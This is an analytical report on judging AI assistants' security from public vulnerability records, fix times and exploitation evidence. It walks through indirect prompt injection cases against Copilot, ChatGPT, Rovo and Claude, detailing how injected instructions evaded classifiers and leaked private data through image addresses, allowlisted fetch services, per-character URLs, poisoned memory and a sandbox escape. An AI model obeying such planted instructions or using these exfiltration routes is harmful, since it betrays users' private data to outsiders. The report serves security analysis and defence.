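# Judging an AI assistant's security from its patch history and observed exploitation

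## How flaws in AI assistants are found, fixed and recorded

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, a system that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Well-known examples are Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Many assistants now also read their user's email and files, browse the web, run code and send messages, which makes them worth attacking. Companies buying an assistant, and regulators or researchers assessing one, usually can't inspect its internals, but they can consult the public record of which flaws people have reported, how fast the vendor fixed them, and whether anyone has seen attackers use them.

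Flaws in AI assistants are recorded using formats developed for ordinary software. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in a product that lets an attacker do something its maker or user did not allow. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, a voluntary international effort, assigns publicly known vulnerabilities unique numbers and publishes an entry for each, called a CVE record. Its definition of a vulnerability includes behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one, so it can cover a language model that follows instructions from someone not authorised to give them.

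### The life of one flaw

The repair of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is easy to follow because some dates that normally stay private are public. Reddy and Gujral (2025) set out the sequence in *EchoLeak*. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the company Aim Security, built a working demonstration in which a single email to an employee caused Copilot to send internal company data to an outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which began repairs in the spring and put a full fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft published a notice on 11 June, the same day Aim published its research. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft said it had no evidence of real attacks.

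The report-to-fix time, meaning the time from a private report to the release of a fix, was therefore about four months. The exposure window is longer because it starts with the release of the flawed version. Public records rarely contain enough information to calculate it, because a CVE record can list the affected versions of a product but has no field for the date the flaw was introduced.

Aim and Microsoft were following coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. The deadline is commonly 90 days, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI is changing vulnerability research. The review points out that the practice relies on the assumption that nobody else will find the same flaw before the fix arrives. *SoK* cites an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws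 each year. That figure is for conventional software and may not apply to attacks that consist of ordinary sentences.

Vendors also pay for reports through bug bounties, and Google runs one for its AI products. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google staff reproduce new attacks, check them for duplicates, assign them to owners and enter them in an internal catalogue. Outsiders learn only about the entries that Google or the finder makes public. Some reports don't lead to a fix. The security company Tenable recorded in *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* that the vendor did not consider the finding a security issue and would not release a fix.

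When a flaw is made public, it usually gets a CVE record and a security advisory, which is the vendor's public notice of the flaw, whom it affected and how the vendor fixed it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, govern who writes the record. The authorised organisation whose remit fits best, often the product's own maker, gets the first chance to assign a CVE number, and must publish the record within 72 hours of making the number public. Advisories can be very short. The official description of EchoLeak, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, is one sentence, which states that "AI command injection in M365 Copilot" lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The details of how the attack worked came from Aim.

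Most records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The base score rates the flaw itself, including whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much damage could follow. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is. Scorers also disagree. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds its own scores to CVE records, gave it 7.5 (high). Yet *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that both described a flaw that anyone could exploit over a network without privileges or help from the user. A buyer who counts only critical flaws would include EchoLeak under Microsoft's score but not under the NVD's.

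The last possible entry records exploitation in the wild, which means the use of a flaw against real victims rather than in a researcher's demonstration. If somebody notices the exploitation, the flaw may go into a list such as the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue of the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

Real flaws often depart from this order. Attackers can exploit a flaw before anyone discloses it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an earlier study that searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. A flaw can also become public before a fix is available. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traced flaws in open-source Java packages and found that a fixed release was ready by the time of the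 NVD entry in a little over 80% of cases. For 106 flaws the release came later, and projects that depended on those packages waited weeks to months with a publicly known flaw and no fix to install.

Most steps also leave no public date. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked for the dates of each step for all 3,758 vulnerabilities with some evidence of exploitation in one large open database. They found a disclosure date for 98.1% and dated evidence of a patch for 15.7%, but no dates for when a vendor received or acknowledged a report. Report-to-fix time is the figure people most often want when they judge a vendor, and these records don't contain enough to compute it for even one exploited flaw. It has to come from finders' own accounts, as with EchoLeak, or from disclosure programmes that publish their timelines.

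### Indirect prompt injection

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which the assistant follows instructions hidden in an email, web page or document it reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a simple example involving the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. An attacker sends the user an email containing an order to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Some time afterwards, the user is going away and wants the agent to write an automatic reply. The agent comes across the email, treats the order as genuine and resigns on the user's behalf instead. The attacker needs only the user's email address, not access to the user's account or computer. OpenAI found this attack itself, using a language model it had trained to look for such weaknesses.

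A language model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the same layers of the network process all of them. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes the consequence as the lack of a hard architectural boundary between instructions and data. The model may therefore follow orders in the email that a human secretary would know to ignore.

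Ordinary software has had a similar problem, SQL injection, and has largely solved it. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that comparing the two misleads people, because a language model has no separate channel for data and only predicts the next token. It concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

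Developers try to mark the difference, for example by wrapping outside text in labels or adding a warning not to obey it. These markings help, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), but they do not create a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the speaker mainly by how the text sounds, so a command that sounds like the user can carry the user's authority whatever its label.

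An injection that reaches the inbox does not always succeed. The model may read a hidden instruction and carry on with the user's task, but follow the same instruction when it is worded slightly differently. Resistance to injection is therefore a matter of degree, which makes it harder to say when a flaw has been fixed.

### What "fixed" means

AI assistants have three kinds of security flaws. Some are ordinary bugs in the software around the model, such as a link filter that misses one way of writing a link. In others, the model follows injected instructions. In the third kind, the assistant has permission to read or do more than its task needs.

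Developers fix a bug by changing the code. They can write a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one, and users can then tell from the version number whether their copy is still vulnerable. CVE records were designed for this kind of repair.

When a model follows instructions in text it should ignore, the vendor can retrain the model or filter its input. OpenAI responded to the attacks it had found by training a new version of the Atlas agent against them and rolling it out to all users. At Google, according to Gavish, engineers first change a configuration setting to block the specific attack, which is faster than retraining. They then generate many variants of the attack and retrain the filters and the Gemini model on those. Google tests a defence by comparing the results of simulated attacks with and without it. This can show that attacks succeed less often, but not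 that the weakness is gone. OpenAI wrote in its post about the Atlas update that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Under the CVE rules, getting around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should generally not count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw of its own. The rule does not mention prompt-injection filters, but read literally, it would let a vendor decide that many new wordings that get past a filter are not vulnerabilities, and they would then get no CVE record.

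When an assistant's permissions are too wide, the fix is to remove an ability. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way of sending data out. Removing any one of them prevents attackers from stealing data through that combination. GitHub did so in 2025 after a researcher reported, through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, that Copilot Chat could leak private source code. According to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying images at all. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, goes further. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. However an attacker words an instruction, the model can't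 use a connection that doesn't exist. Users lose some features in this mode, which is presumably why OpenAI leaves it optional and considers it unnecessary for most of them.

Serious attacks tend to need several faults together. In EchoLeak, Copilot followed instructions in an outsider's email, had access to the organisation's internal content, and had a route by which data could leave. A vendor that only closes the route stops the theft and can truthfully announce a fix, but the model remains as easy to mislead as before.

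### Hosted and installed assistants

A hosted assistant, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot, runs on the vendor's servers. An installed assistant, such as Claude Code, runs on the user's own machine or servers. This difference determines who can repair a flaw. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak with a server-side fix, a change the vendor makes on its own servers, which protected even customers who didn't know about the flaw. A fix for installed software must still be installed on each machine after the vendor releases it. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that in large organisations a patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. In some products, the program runs on the user's computer and the model runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can deploy a retrained model overnight, but a bug in the program remains until the program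 is updated.

Where the assistant runs also affects who can see an attack. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers used a crafted email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature collect private data from a Gmail inbox and send it to an outside address. It worked every time in their repeated tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request left from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or in the monitoring on their organisation's computers. David C advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything that goes into and comes out of the model. With a hosted assistant, the vendor holds much of that material. An installed assistant can leave traces on a machine that its owner controls, but the owner has to check for them.

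Users of an installed assistant need an advisory because they have to update it, while users of a hosted one have nothing to do. The CVE Program once excluded flaws in hosted products by reserving CVE numbers for software that customers control or can install, a rule the Cloud Security Alliance criticised as unsuited to cloud services. Under the current rules, nobody may refuse a number solely because a product is a cloud service or an AI system, and records that concern only hosted products carry a special tag. SecurityWeek reported that Google Cloud would assign numbers to its critical flaws even when customers don't need to act.

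The rules still tie a record to publication. They recommend but do not require disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or when others have to act, and a vendor must not assign a number to a flaw that nobody is going to disclose. A vendor can therefore find and fix a flaw in its hosted assistant without leaving a public trace. Customers may still have good reason to want a public record, because the fix does nothing about data that had already leaked.

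### The question

Judging an AI assistant's security means estimating whether a future attacker with time, money and a motive could turn it against the person using it. The public record covers only the flaws people have found, the attacks they have noticed and the fixes they have published. A long list of CVE records may point to a weak product or to one that many people have examined closely. Lbath and colleagues counted 2.3 times as many CVE records in 2026 as in 2025, and more searching is a likelier cause than software becoming twice as bad in a year. A short or empty list is harder to interpret because, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy caution, a lack of evidence of exploitation does not establish that none took place. How much, then, should quick fixes and an absence of known attacks raise confidence that an assistant would withstand a determined attacker?

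## How long vendors take to fix reported flaws

The number of days a vendor takes to fix a flaw depends heavily on when the count starts and stops. Report-to-fix time leaves out the time before anyone reported the flaw and the time users take to install the fix, both of which are part of the exposure window.

Suppose a vendor ships a flaw in January 2016 and a researcher reports it in January 2026. The vendor releases a fix 40 days later, and a customer installs it 60 days after that. The report-to-fix time is 40 days, which most people would call quick, but the customer's exposure window is ten years and 100 days. If the vendor had released the fix in 20 days instead, the window would have been about half of one percent shorter.

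Lbath and colleagues found that reports of severe bugs at least ten years old became much more frequent in 2026. Between July and October, the monthly rate was 6 to 11 times the rate for 2025. That comparison covers only bugs whose age is known, which includes most bugs in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of the others, so the data can't establish a typical exposure window for software in general.

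Installing fixes adds further delay. Lbath and colleagues cite research covering 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which half had the fix after 27 days where programs updated themselves silently, and after 41 days where users had to act. They also cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

Hosted assistants have no installation delay, because a server-side fix reaches everyone at once. But outsiders usually can't tell when a hosted assistant acquired a flaw, so the start of the window is still hard to date. A server-side fix may also leave earlier damage in place. *CoSnitch* (2026), from the data-security company Varonis, describes a flaw in Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot Personal, that let a web page write an attacker's instructions into the assistant's permanent memory. The instructions survived password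 changes and stayed until the user deleted them. Closing that route keeps new instructions out, but someone still has to remove the old ones.

### Ordinary software

The Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme run by the security company Trend Micro, gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw and publishes the dates of each report and release. Its advisory *Microsoft Windows searchConnector-ms NTLM Response Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists a report to Microsoft on 7 November 2025 and public release on 12 February 2026, 97 days later.

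That case was close to average. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of the programme's 14,738 advisories, spread evenly over time, and measured the days from report to release for flaws that vendors had fixed. The yearly median stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026, and did not change noticeably even in 2026, when the number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled. The most recent quarter had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, but it covered only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

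A median fix time that stays just under a 120-day deadline for a decade probably reflects the deadline as much as the difficulty of the repairs. Vendors have other work and can put off a fix that isn't due for three months. This baseline therefore compares an AI vendor with companies that knew when the details of each flaw would become public.

Google's Chrome developers are faster. They fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report named an AI system as the finder, the fix took 16 to 26 days. Lbath and colleagues do not establish why. Working demonstrations, which make flaws easier to reproduce, might explain part of the difference, as might the kinds of bug that AI systems find. Chrome's repair time therefore varies considerably depending on which reports one counts.

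Many reports never get as far as a fix. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that send security reports to the people who maintain other organisations' software, and found that the share of reports fixed varied enormously:

| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI bug-finder | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, Google's research team, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
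| syzbot, an automated tester for Linux, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reports reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| XBOW, an AI bug-finder, on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, reports sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Big Sleep and Project Zero send small numbers of selected reports, while the other four rows cover reports sent in bulk. Maintainers fixed between 5% and 26% of the bulk reports, depending on the programme. Low fix rates predate language models, since the syzbot figures cover 2019 to 2023. How reports are sent can't explain the whole gap between selected and bulk reports, because the programmes also differ in what they test and how serious their findings are, and maintainers have had less time to deal with the recent reports. Still, how a vendor handles a report from a well-known research team may be a poor guide to how it handles other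 reports.

### AI assistants

Most of the dates for assistants come from the companies that found the flaws. The table lists eight cases in which an attacker could make an assistant send private data to an outside server. Rovo is the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, which includes Jira and Confluence. Where a source gives only a month, the last column shows the shortest and longest possible times.

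| Flaw | Assistant | Reported | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT | 18 June 2025 | early August 2025 | about 50 |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | September 2025 | mid-December 2025 | about 76 to 105 |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90 to 150 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | 31 August 2025 | by 13 January 2026 | at most 135 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230 to 260 |
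| RovoBlast | Rovo | 4 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 246 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | no date given | by 4 June 2026 | unknown |
| File attack on Rovo | Rovo | 23 May 2026 | still open on 5 August 2026 | at least 74 |

These eight published cases are not a representative sample. The vendors' fix times ranged from about half the usual time for ordinary software to more than double it. All eight flaws were in hosted assistants, so the work of getting updates onto customers' machines doesn't explain the slow fixes.

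RovoBlast is the case with the most detailed timeline. An attacker could put instructions in a link, and Rovo would carry them out when a signed-in user clicked it. According to Bugcrowd's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* (2026), the finder reported the flaw on 4 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles such reports for vendors. Triage, the step in which someone confirms a report and ranks its urgency, was complete 63 days later, on 6 January 2026. The finder received $6,000, and Atlassian deployed a fix 183 days after triage. About a quarter of the 246 days between report and fix had therefore passed before triage was complete. The record doesn't show what happened during the rest, so outsiders can't tell whether the repair was hard or the report waited in a queue.

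The end dates in the table are less certain than they look. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that Microsoft learned of Reprompt, which Varonis also found, on 31 August 2025 and fixed it 135 days later with its regular updates on 13 January 2026. But Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) states only that Microsoft confirmed the flaw was patched "as of today's date", and Windows Central (2026) also has it patched "as of" 13 January. Microsoft may have changed its servers earlier, so 135 days is an upper limit. The end date for CoSnitch is clearer because Varonis dates the patches themselves to 18 August 2026, the day Microsoft (2026) first published its advisory.

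The measured time to fix ShadowLeak depends on which end date is used. The security company Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and heard about the fix on 3 September, 77 days later. However, ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) puts the patch itself in early August, after about 50 days, so users were protected roughly a month before Radware knew. The August date is the better measure of how fast OpenAI repairs flaws, though September is more useful for judging how well it keeps finders informed.

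SearchLeak, a critical flaw in one of the most widely sold assistants, can't be used to estimate how quickly Microsoft fixes reported flaws, because neither the date it was reported nor the date it was fixed is known. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, states that Microsoft had already fully dealt with the flaw and that users don't need to do anything, but it doesn't give the date of the fix. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), written for Varonis, describes the attack in detail but doesn't mention when Varonis reported it.

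Start dates can be unclear too. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and got an automatic reply that pointed to Bugcrowd. A week later, Tenable was still explaining that its support ticket concerned a security flaw. One could count from the first message or from the day OpenAI had the technical details. Tenable's page lists no deployed solution, so it gives no end date.

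Two companies, Varonis and Radware, found six of the eight flaws in the table, and four of the eight concern Microsoft's assistants. Companies that find flaws choose which ones to write up, and a data-security company has commercial reasons to publish the dramatic ones. A dull flaw that a vendor fixed in a week is unlikely to get a name. The table also leaves out flaws that vendors find in their own products, because nobody outside reported them. In ordinary software, the number of such flaws is growing. Lbath and colleagues note that three vendors have shipped many times more fixes after searching their own code.

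The table can't support a ranking of Microsoft, OpenAI and Atlassian because fix times vary too much even within one company. Microsoft took between three and five months to fix EchoLeak and between seven and a half and nine months to fix CoSnitch.

### Reports that are still open

The last row of the table comes from a separate attack on Rovo, in which the attacker hides instructions in a file that the user uploads. PromptArmor (2026), an AI security company, reported it to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number two days later. It followed up twice, heard nothing more and published its findings on 5 August. The Hacker News (2026) found no update to that report by 8 August and could not tell whether the July fix for RovoBlast also affected this attack.

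Counting only completed repairs usually makes a vendor look faster, because slow repairs are more likely than quick ones to be unfinished when someone compiles the figures. Atlassian's record on Rovo, for example, would show one flaw fixed in 246 days, however long the other reported flaw stayed open.

Suppose a vendor has received five reports. It fixed three of them, after 30, 60 and 135 days, and the other two are still open after 90 and 200 days. The median for the three fixed reports is 60 days. Counting the open reports as if they were fixed today gives 30, 60, 90, 135 and 200 days, with a median of 90. This is still too low, because the open reports will take longer than their current 90 and 200 days, by an unknown amount.

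Some reported flaws are still unfixed when the data end, just as some patients are still alive when a medical study ends. Medical researchers commonly handle this with the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which counts each case for as long as it was observed and then drops it. Applied to repairs, it estimates the share of reports still unfixed after a given number of days. On each day with a fix, one multiplies the current share by the fraction of reports under observation that remained unfixed after that day.

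| Day | What happens | Reports under observation | Estimated share still unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | one fix | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 60 | one fix | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 90 | one open report drops out | 3 | 60% |
| 135 | one fix | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 200 | one open report drops out | 1 | 30% |

The median is day 135, the first day on which the share of reports still unfixed is half or less. That is more than twice the 60-day median for the fixed reports alone. The report that dropped out on day 90 counts as unfixed on days 30 and 60, but it doesn't affect the calculation after day 90 because its later status is not yet known.

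The estimate is fragile because it rests on so few cases. If the vendor fixed the 90-day report on the following day, the share would fall to 40% on day 91 and the median would drop from 135 days to 91. The method also assumes that reports that drop out were as likely to get a fix soon as those that stayed. That assumption fails if finders publish because a vendor has gone quiet. A report that the vendor has refused to fix needs different treatment, because it will stay unfixed however long one waits. Deleting such reports would improve the vendor's figures each time it refused one.

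The long Zero Day Initiative series has this bias to some extent because its medians cover only fixed cases. The problem is much worse for bulk reports. Maintainers had fixed 165 of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly, so a median repair time for those 165 would describe only about one report in twenty. The whole group has no median yet because far fewer than half of the reports have a fix. The Kaplan-Meier method cannot correct this bias in the eight assistant cases, because it accounts for reports that are known to be open but not for reports that nobody has made public.

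### Whether speed predicts safety

How much a quick repair reduces risk depends on how likely attackers are to find the same flaw before it is fixed. For conventional software, one estimate is that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year. If the daily chance of rediscovery is constant, the total is roughly 0.8% over 50 days and 3.9% over the 246 days that Atlassian took to fix RovoBlast. On that estimate, nearly 200 extra days add about three percentage points of risk, so speed would matter rather little for any one flaw.

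The true figure for assistants is probably higher. Varonis notes in its Reprompt article that other companies had already described the same kind of link, Tenable for ChatGPT and LayerX for the search assistant Perplexity, so anyone who had read their work knew where to look in Copilot. Two companies also independently found ways to make Rovo leak data and reported them within seven months of each other. Conventional flaws may be getting easier to rediscover as well. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026. Attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

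Fast fixes could also be a sign of a working security team. To fix a flaw quickly, a vendor needs someone to read the report, someone able to reproduce the attack, a developer responsible for the affected part and a safe way to release changes. A vendor that repeatedly fixes flaws quickly probably has all of these, and they should help with the next attack too. Long silences suggest that something is missing. PromptArmor reports that Atlassian left two follow-ups unanswered, which is more worrying than a slow repair with regular updates because Atlassian gave no sign that anyone was working on the problem.

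Research on breaches gives this argument some indirect support. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) tried to forecast security incidents from signs of poor management visible from outside an organisation's network. Its statistical model, trained on more than 1,000 reported incidents, used 258 measurements, including wrongly configured servers and spam coming from the organisation's own addresses. The model flagged about 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident, and wrongly flagged about 10% of those that did not.

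But those organisations were operators, which ran software and installed other companies' patches. An operator that patches late can be breached directly through attacks that are already public, while a vendor that writes patches slowly leaves its customers open to a flaw that may still be secret. The two kinds of delay have different causes and consequences, so a result about operators may not apply to vendors such as Microsoft or OpenAI.

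A proper test on AI vendors would need the dates of all reports, including open and rejected ones, and a later measure of security that doesn't depend on repair speed. For example, one could check whether the vendors that fixed flaws fastest in one year had the assistants that were hardest to attack in the next. The published cases can't replace such a test because their outcomes hardly differ, with no known victims whether the repair took four months or eight. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, and Microsoft had none for EchoLeak. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* (2026), the company reported none for SearchLeak either. The Hacker News notes that neither disclosure about Rovo contains evidence of real attacks.

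Report-to-fix time could also mislead because it would favour a quick filter over a slower but more thorough fix. A vendor can often block the demonstrated attack with a filter in days, while a redesign that removes the underlying weakness may take months. PromptArmor traced its file attack to the lack of any check, before Rovo opened a web address, on whether Rovo had composed that address itself. Atlassian could perhaps block the wording in PromptArmor's demonstration within a week. Adding the missing check everywhere Rovo opens addresses, without breaking features that customers use, would presumably take longer and protect customers better.

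The timelines for the eight cases above don't distinguish the first block from the lasting change, so a reader can't tell which one the vendor was timing. Vendors could deal with this by publishing both dates for each flaw. Google's practice of blocking an attack with a setting and then retraining its model would fit that format easily.

OpenAI's two cases show how much the measured time to fix depends on whether related flaws are counted separately or together. Radware reported ZombieAgent to OpenAI in September 2025, the same month it learned that OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* explains that ChatGPT by then refused to add data to web addresses, and that the new attack got round this by supplying a ready-made address for each letter or digit. Counted separately, ShadowLeak took OpenAI about 50 days to fix and ZombieAgent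 about three months. If both are the same weakness, in which a stranger's text can make ChatGPT leak private data through the addresses it opens, the fix took about six months, from 18 June to mid-December.

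## Whether a fix removes the weakness or only one route to it

To steal data through an assistant, an attacker needs a way to get instructions to the model (an entry) and a way to get the data out (an exit). A fix that closes one entry or exit may leave others open. This seems to have happened with the two ChatGPT flaws, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, and Microsoft Copilot has had a longer series of similar flaws.

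### Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot (for organisations) and Copilot Personal (for consumers) have different safeguards, so a flaw in one followed by a similar flaw in the other doesn't prove that a fix failed.

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, started with an email containing instructions for Copilot. Microsoft had a classifier to separate suspicious text from harmless text, but Aim got past it by wording the instructions as a request to the human recipient. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and added an image to its answer, with internal data in the image's web address. The browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

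Two more safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed a notation that puts the address separately from the link. The browser loaded images only from sites on an approved list, but according to Reddy and Gujral, the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives, and this service passed the request to the attacker's server.

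Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft has since begun stripping links in that notation and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft's patches reportedly also added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. The stripping limits what an email can contain, but the model can still follow instructions in the remaining text. EchoLeak also involved more than one route. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) states that Aim reported several attack chains to Microsoft.

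Reprompt was an attack on Copilot Personal that used links with a question included in the web address, which Copilot fills in for the user. If a victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link that an attacker had prepared, the attacker's text ran as though the victim had typed it. That text could tell Copilot to put private details in a web address and open it, which sent the details to the attacker's server. A safeguard removed such details from the first request but not from later ones, so the attacker told Copilot to do everything twice. The server could then reply with further instructions, so one click was enough to start a long exchange. Varonis reports that Microsoft patched the flaw, but doesn't describe the change. It also reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected.

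SearchLeak used the same kind of entry in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search feature. Taler writes that the Varonis researchers were surprised to find it working there. The attack sent data out in a similar way to EchoLeak. Microsoft made images in Copilot's answers harmless by converting the answer's code to plain text, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The approved list allowed Bing, whose image search fetches any address it receives, so Bing delivered the data as Teams had. Taler considers all three weaknesses necessary to the attack, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing the link, the timing or the Bing service. Taler does not mention which Microsoft chose.

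Like Reprompt, CoSnitch targeted Copilot Personal and combined a prepared link with Copilot's page-opening feature. Varonis reports that the text in the link ran immediately in Reprompt, but in CoSnitch it waited for the user to press Enter unless the link also contained an undocumented setting. Microsoft may have added the Enter requirement between the two attacks, though Varonis doesn't claim this. The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot by repeatedly asking it why such a link could not work.

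Varonis reported CoSnitch a month before Microsoft announced the Reprompt fix, so CoSnitch was apparently a neighbouring route that the fix left open rather than a flaw found in the fix afterwards. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that the public does not know how Microsoft fixed CoSnitch.

The clearest repeat came in December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes ReLeak, a set of flaws found by the team behind EchoLeak, which now works for the network-security company Cato Networks. An email could again make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential data without a click, and Microsoft's protections against injected instructions again failed to stop it. The team found three exits:

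- Copilot put the data in an image address, which Bing then fetched.
- Copilot created a document containing an address, which Microsoft's background systems later opened.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data out of its sandbox, a sealed-off area that was supposed to have no outside connection.

The team reported these flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. That was more than a year after the EchoLeak fix and about two months after Microsoft announced that it had dealt with SearchLeak. Bing had therefore become a way to get data out again, or had remained one, although ReLeak may have used a different Bing feature. The sandbox had leaked before too. Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* describes ChatMate, an attack by the security company Rubrik in which instructions in a document led Copilot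 to break out of the sandbox through a bug in Microsoft's cloud software. Microsoft had fixed that bug in April.

### ChatGPT

In ShadowLeak, the attacker used tiny or white text to hide instructions in an email, which led ChatGPT to open the attacker's web address with private details added to the end. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) stresses that this request came from OpenAI's servers, so a list of approved sites in the user's browser would not have stopped it.

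OpenAI then prohibited ChatGPT from changing web addresses, but the ZombieAgent attack got around the rule by supplying a ready-made address for each character. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening these addresses one after another, with numbered versions to keep the characters in order.

The rule failed because choosing between addresses also conveys information. With 26 letters, 10 digits and a space, there are 37 choices, so each request can carry log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits. A single request could carry a whole sentence in the old attack but only one character in the new one. OpenAI had made the theft slower and more conspicuous, but data could still be stolen.

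Radware found a similar gap in the rules for ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about the user between conversations. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after it had read a connected account such as Gmail. ChatGPT could still use its memory first and then read the account, so an attacker could plant a standing instruction in memory that made ChatGPT read a malicious email each time the user sent a message.

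The letter-by-letter method of leaking data later worked on Claude. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic had limited Claude's web tool to addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned, but the web tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul found this gap and built a site that led Claude from link to link and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by removing the tool's ability to follow links on pages it had fetched, a broader change than blocking Paul's site or wording.

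### Why similar flaws keep appearing

The cases differ in how closely each one repeats an earlier one.

| Flaw | Product | Entry | Exit | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | email | image address, fetched by Teams | some links and images stripped from incoming content |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | link | page opened by Copilot | not stated |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot search | link | image address, fetched by Bing | not stated |
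| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | link | page opened by Copilot | not stated |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | email | Bing, documents or sandbox | not stated |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT | email | address with data added | ban on changing addresses |
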